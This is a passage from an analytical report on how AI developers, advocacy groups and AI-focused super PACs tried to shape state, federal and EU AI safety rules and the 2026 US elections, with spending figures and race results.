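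A company may simply give to groups that agree with it when a shared concern comes up. The timing makes this explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out. Either way, a regulator who receives similar letters from a company and four charities may think that five independent organisations have reached the same view, without knowing that the company funds the charities.

The same could happen with AI safety groups. If Coefficient Giving funds several groups that ask an agency for stricter audits, their letters aren't fully independent evidence, even if their authors are all sincere. Unlike a company, a foundation doesn't profit from the rule, but officials should still know about the connection. Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action is a hybrid case because a developer is paying for advocacy that may lead to stricter rules for itself and its competitors.

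### The Action Plan and the federal testers

The White House's consultation on its AI Action Plan was a much poorer test of influence than an ordinary rulemaking. The White House asked the public for ideas in February 2025, received more than 10,000 comments, and published the plan in July. It had not published a draft to compare with the final plan, and it did not have to respond to comments.

OpenAI had used the consultation to ask for relief from state AI laws. In the plan, the administration proposed to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding federal money and to limit funding for states with burdensome ones. This is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the plan, but Trump had ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in his first week back in office, and many others in the industry also wanted relief from state laws. Investors who knew David Sacks, who was advising the president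 from inside the White House, had little need to submit a comment because they could speak to him directly.

Developers have a closer relationship with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. In August 2024, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major new models before and after release. The government sought this access, but the agreements also gave the companies' engineers regular contact with the officials who were working out what makes a good safety test. The companies got that contact because they owned the models, and a company without one could not have bought an equivalent position through political contributions.

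These voluntary agreements could become more valuable if states accepted them in place of compliance with state law. OpenAI asked Newsom for this in August 2025, along with credit for following Europe's code of practice. Six months later State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met those conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

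Pairing those two alternatives is unusual, so OpenAI is a likely source of the idea, either directly or through its letter to Newsom, which the drafters may have read. SB 315, the law Illinois enacted, contains no such shield from liability and allows a federal substitute only if the federal rules require equivalent audits. Cunningham later became one of SB 315's chief co-sponsors.

### Which agencies will write the rules?

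New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has the widest powers of the three states' agencies. It can require developers to submit their frameworks, or more information after an incident, and their schedules for reporting risks from internal models need its approval, but it can't order them to make a model safer. A developer that wants light paperwork will therefore have reason to court the department's staff, who have far more discretion than their counterparts in California.

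If the office proposes formal rules, outsiders will be able to compare the proposal, the comments and the final text, which would give them better evidence than exists for almost any change to the bill itself. The Yackees' results suggest checking whether the rules move towards the developers' comments. But the businesses they studied often faced little organised opposition, whereas the office can expect detailed comments from safety groups with expert staff.

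Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a list of federal laws or guidance that developers may follow instead of the state's. The statute sets conditions, but someone will have to judge whether a federal audit is "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois one. That judgment could determine how much of the law applies to a company, and few people outside the industry are likely to notice it.

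LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after several AI systems had behaved dangerously, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order goes beyond what the legislature passed, and it moves the next dispute to the agencies, where there are no recorded votes. In Washington that month, leading AI executives endorsed a vision that favored self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

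### How Europe wrote its version

The European Union (EU) let its regulators settle the details of safety frameworks after it passed its AI Act, and it kept a much better record of who took part. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission asked independent experts to draft. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired one of the safety groups. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others signed up to take part, and the experts published three drafts before the final code in July 2025.

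The participants didn't have equal access. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the work. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that civil society organisations were mostly limited to large online meetings and written feedback. Campaigners also disliked how the drafts changed. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the main list of risks in the early drafts, but by the third draft developers only had to consider it as a possible addition.

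The changes between drafts don't show who asked for them, which is also true in Sacramento. The experts also had other reasons to shorten the code. The workshops didn't satisfy every company either. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European code also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. This is good evidence that the form doesn't depend on American campaign money, or even on companies drafting the rules. The European code differs in the outside checks it adds. Developers must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report the theft of a model's weights within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Commission can test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company that takes in $10 billion.

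The officials who gave developers those workshops do not run for office, so a campaign contribution could not have bought a place. Developers got places because the code would regulate them. Money still helped, because answering three long drafts in a few months was much easier for organizations that could pay lawyers and engineers than for a small charity.

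## Did the election spending of 2026 change what lawmakers would write?

Unlike the officials who ran Europe's workshops, American lawmakers have to win elections. By November 3, 2026, super PACs focused on AI had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Citation Needed's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). A super PAC can't offer a candidate a contribution in return for a meeting, but it can reward her with supportive ads or threaten her with attack ads.

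The threat of attack ads could change a bill without anyone asking for a change. A state legislator who sees a colleague attacked over an audit requirement may leave audits out of her own bill, and no letter or draft would record why. Showing that this happened requires evidence that legislators changed or dropped provisions because they hoped for supportive ads or feared attack ads.

Both main networks made their terms public. Leading the Future, which wants one federal framework in place of state laws, launched with a threat to run negative ads against candidates whose AI policies "stifle innovation", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Public First is the Anthropic-backed network that wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that its parent nonprofit sent candidates for Congress,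 governor and attorney general a questionnaire about whistleblower protections and how federal and state policymakers should share responsibility for AI. Candidates who answered were in effect giving their position on preemption to people who were deciding whom to support, which is closer to access than an ad is.

### Where the money went

Leading the Future had spent $37.6 million on 50 races by early December 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went to attacks on Democrats, nearly all of it against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The network spent the next largest amount, $5.2 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent no more than $1.4 million on any other candidate.

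Public First had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by October 22, $13.2 million of it to support Bores (Citation Needed's *Public First*). The rest went to candidates of both parties, including $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and just under $1 million for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

Meta concentrated on state races, where totals are harder to establish. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a Tech Oversight Project estimate that more than $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state contests by August. In late June *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, listed two of Meta's committees as dormant, one of them with $45 million, so Meta had probably not yet spent most of the $65 million it had set aside.

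Most of the ads in Tech Oversight's collection don't discuss AI. A candidate who wins with help from these ads can't claim that voters endorsed her position on AI, but she will know who paid for the ads.

### The attack on Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in October 2025. A month later, Leading the Future pledged to keep him out of Congress because of his work on the RAISE Act. In an early ad, the network warned that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). It later spent about $8 million against him.

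According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, groups that favor AI regulation spent more than twice as much to support him, about $19 million by late June. Public First supplied most of it. You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million. Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include union members and some OpenAI employees, spent $285,000.

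On June 23 Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the two AI companies in his victory speech.

The attack is a poor explanation for the result. Lasher was the favorite, and his former boss, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, put $10 million behind him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is hardly neutral, and Bores also had $19 million of friendly ads in the same months, so nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of the support. The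 support also drew criticism. In a debate on June 4, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology interests paying to elect him, Fortune (2026) reported. The $8 million attack may have lost Bores the election, or it may have gained him votes overall.

The effect on legislation is easier to judge, because both leading candidates had backed the same AI safety law. Leading the Future had attacked the law's chief author and left a co-sponsor alone. Other legislators might conclude that they can safely vote for an AI bill but not take the lead on one.

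Even that lesson soon looked doubtful. The network did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to mount another such attack. Spending records support this, since almost no attack money went against anyone else. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, because Lasher might be worse for the industry. Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as an attempt to spin a failure.

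### Why a win rate says little

After the New York primary, CNBC counted 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Twenty-five had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. The record is unimpressive because the races were not close.

Suppose a committee supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50 percent chance, and its ads change no votes. It should expect 38 wins from the first group and five from the second, or 43 out of 50, which it could advertise as an 86 percent success rate.

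A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent for 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates.

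The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the fall. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The table lists competitive November contests that drew AI money, with totals from Citation Needed's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), published on November 4. The totals include some primary spending. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

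| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
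| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
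| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |

(Later filings raised the South Carolina total, which is why it had reached $5.2 million by December.)

Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, whichever side the AI money was on. Democrats won control of Congress that night, which explains the pattern better than any voter reaction to AI super PACs. The most quoted figure, $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races, is also weak evidence about AI money, because $64 million of it was crypto money in Ohio.

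Spending in safe seats may still buy access. White describes it as a way to reward loyalty, and a member who has received $500,000 of help she didn't need has a reason to take the spender's calls. In an open primary in a safe seat, outside money might even determine who becomes the next member. In March, two Republicans whom Leading the Future backed won primaries in Republican-leaning Texas districts, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). One of them, Jessica Steinmann, also had President Trump's endorsement, which probably helped her more than the network's $500,000.

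### The crypto precedent

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. In 2024 crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million on 67 congressional seats, including $40.1 million on the reelection race of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of the industry. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. Eight months later Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (February 2026) described the AI donors as drawing on this success.

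The order of events fits the claim that lawmakers passed the act partly out of fear. Fairshake has also shown that it can help remove a sitting member. In 2026 it spent nearly $5 million in Texas to replace Representative Al Green with a fellow Democrat, Christian Menefee, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). It also spent about $1 million each to help three House Democrats in safe or likely seats who had voted for the industry's main bills.

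But Brown lost in 2024 in a state that Trump carried easily. Two years later the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him returning to the Senate, and he won. If crypto money decided the first race, it's hard to see why more of it failed in the second.

Trump and the Republicans who took over Congress in 2025 already supported crypto, so the act might have passed without the ads. LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy, argues that Trump badly needed the industry's campaign money in 2024. If so, a friendly president helped crypto more than frightened senators did.

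Crypto is also a narrower subject than AI. Grier and colleagues' sugar study suggests that political money is most effective on issues few voters follow, and Bores told Jenkins that AI, unlike crypto, affects virtually everyone. AI donors copied the crypto donors' method, but on an issue that draws more public interest.

### Did anyone change a bill?

A legislator who drops a bill out of fear has reason to give another explanation, so the record will understate how often this happens. The clearest case of a dropped bill is in Utah, where state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wanted AI companies to publish safety plans. The bill died in early 2026 after pressure from the White House, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), and 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash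 Fuels AI Regulation*, a summary of a Politico report, also mentions industry pressure. Direct pressure from a president of Fiefia's own party is a simpler explanation for the dropped bill than fear of a super PAC.

Fiefia then ran for the state senate, campaigned against AI super PAC money and beat an incumbent whom Leading the Future supported. He now plans to revive the bill.

He had also received money from the other side. In January, days before he introduced the bill, Encode gave his campaign $10,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Encode and another advocacy group had registered lobbyists in Utah in the preceding months, and legislators in Nebraska took up a very similar bill. A direct contribution to a sponsor near the time of drafting bears more closely on purchased access than any ad does. The similar bills suggest that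 the groups supplied the text. The contribution is weaker evidence that the groups shaped the bill, because he must have agreed to sponsor it earlier, and the money looks more like a reward to an ally. The Utah bill failed.

Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Representative Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. He later announced federal legislation to regulate data centers and signaled support for a state AI bill of rights backed by the current governor, Ron DeSantis. Public First ran ads praising Donalds's apparent opposition to federal preemption. If the $5 million was meant to secure a reliable opponent of state regulation, it failed. Public First's praise may have encouraged him, but a candidate for governor also has his own reasons to defend a state's powers.

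Illinois is a better test of deterrence. When legislators there took up SB 315 in May, Leading the Future had already spent more than $2 million on two of the state's congressional primaries, and its campaign against Bores was at its height. The legislators passed the law with only five votes against it and kept the annual audits. The only direct suggestion that the network's spending affected the wording of an enacted AI safety law comes from New York, where one source guessed that the network had "scared" Hochul.

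Some members of Congress seem resigned to outside money. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, told Axios in May that he wanted big money out of politics but that people had to "figure out how to work in that world". He was talking about crypto and pro-Israel groups as well as AI, and he didn't mention changing a bill.

After the vote, the two House proposals of November 19 moved away from what Leading the Future wanted by leaving stricter state laws in force. One author was Maloy, whom Public First had supported with nearly $1 million. That money may have rewarded a member who was already sympathetic, or it may have influenced her. But Utah's Republican legislators were already resisting federal pressure, so she had good reason to defend state law even without the ads.

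### What voters wanted

Public opinion better explains lawmakers' new confidence. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In November, voters restricted data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by an average margin of 49 points, according to Fortune. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the industry's American Innovators Network and has no reason to exaggerate the trend, told Politico that lawmakers became more attracted to AI regulation as the polling grew more negative. Technology lobbyists have meanwhile turned from trying to stop state laws to asking for consistent ones.

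OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future still ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, enough to threaten another politician in 2028.

Voters' anger gives legislators less guidance on the details of a safety law. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to voters had grown faster than any other issue's, but it still ranked only 29th of 39 issues. Voters can also oppose a data center without wanting stricter rules for frontier models. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore won his primary even though his opponent had made Moore's refusal to oppose a large data center a central issue. Someone who votes against a data center is unlikely to know whether her state gives developers 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, so a legislator who changes that deadline has little reason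 to fear losing her vote.
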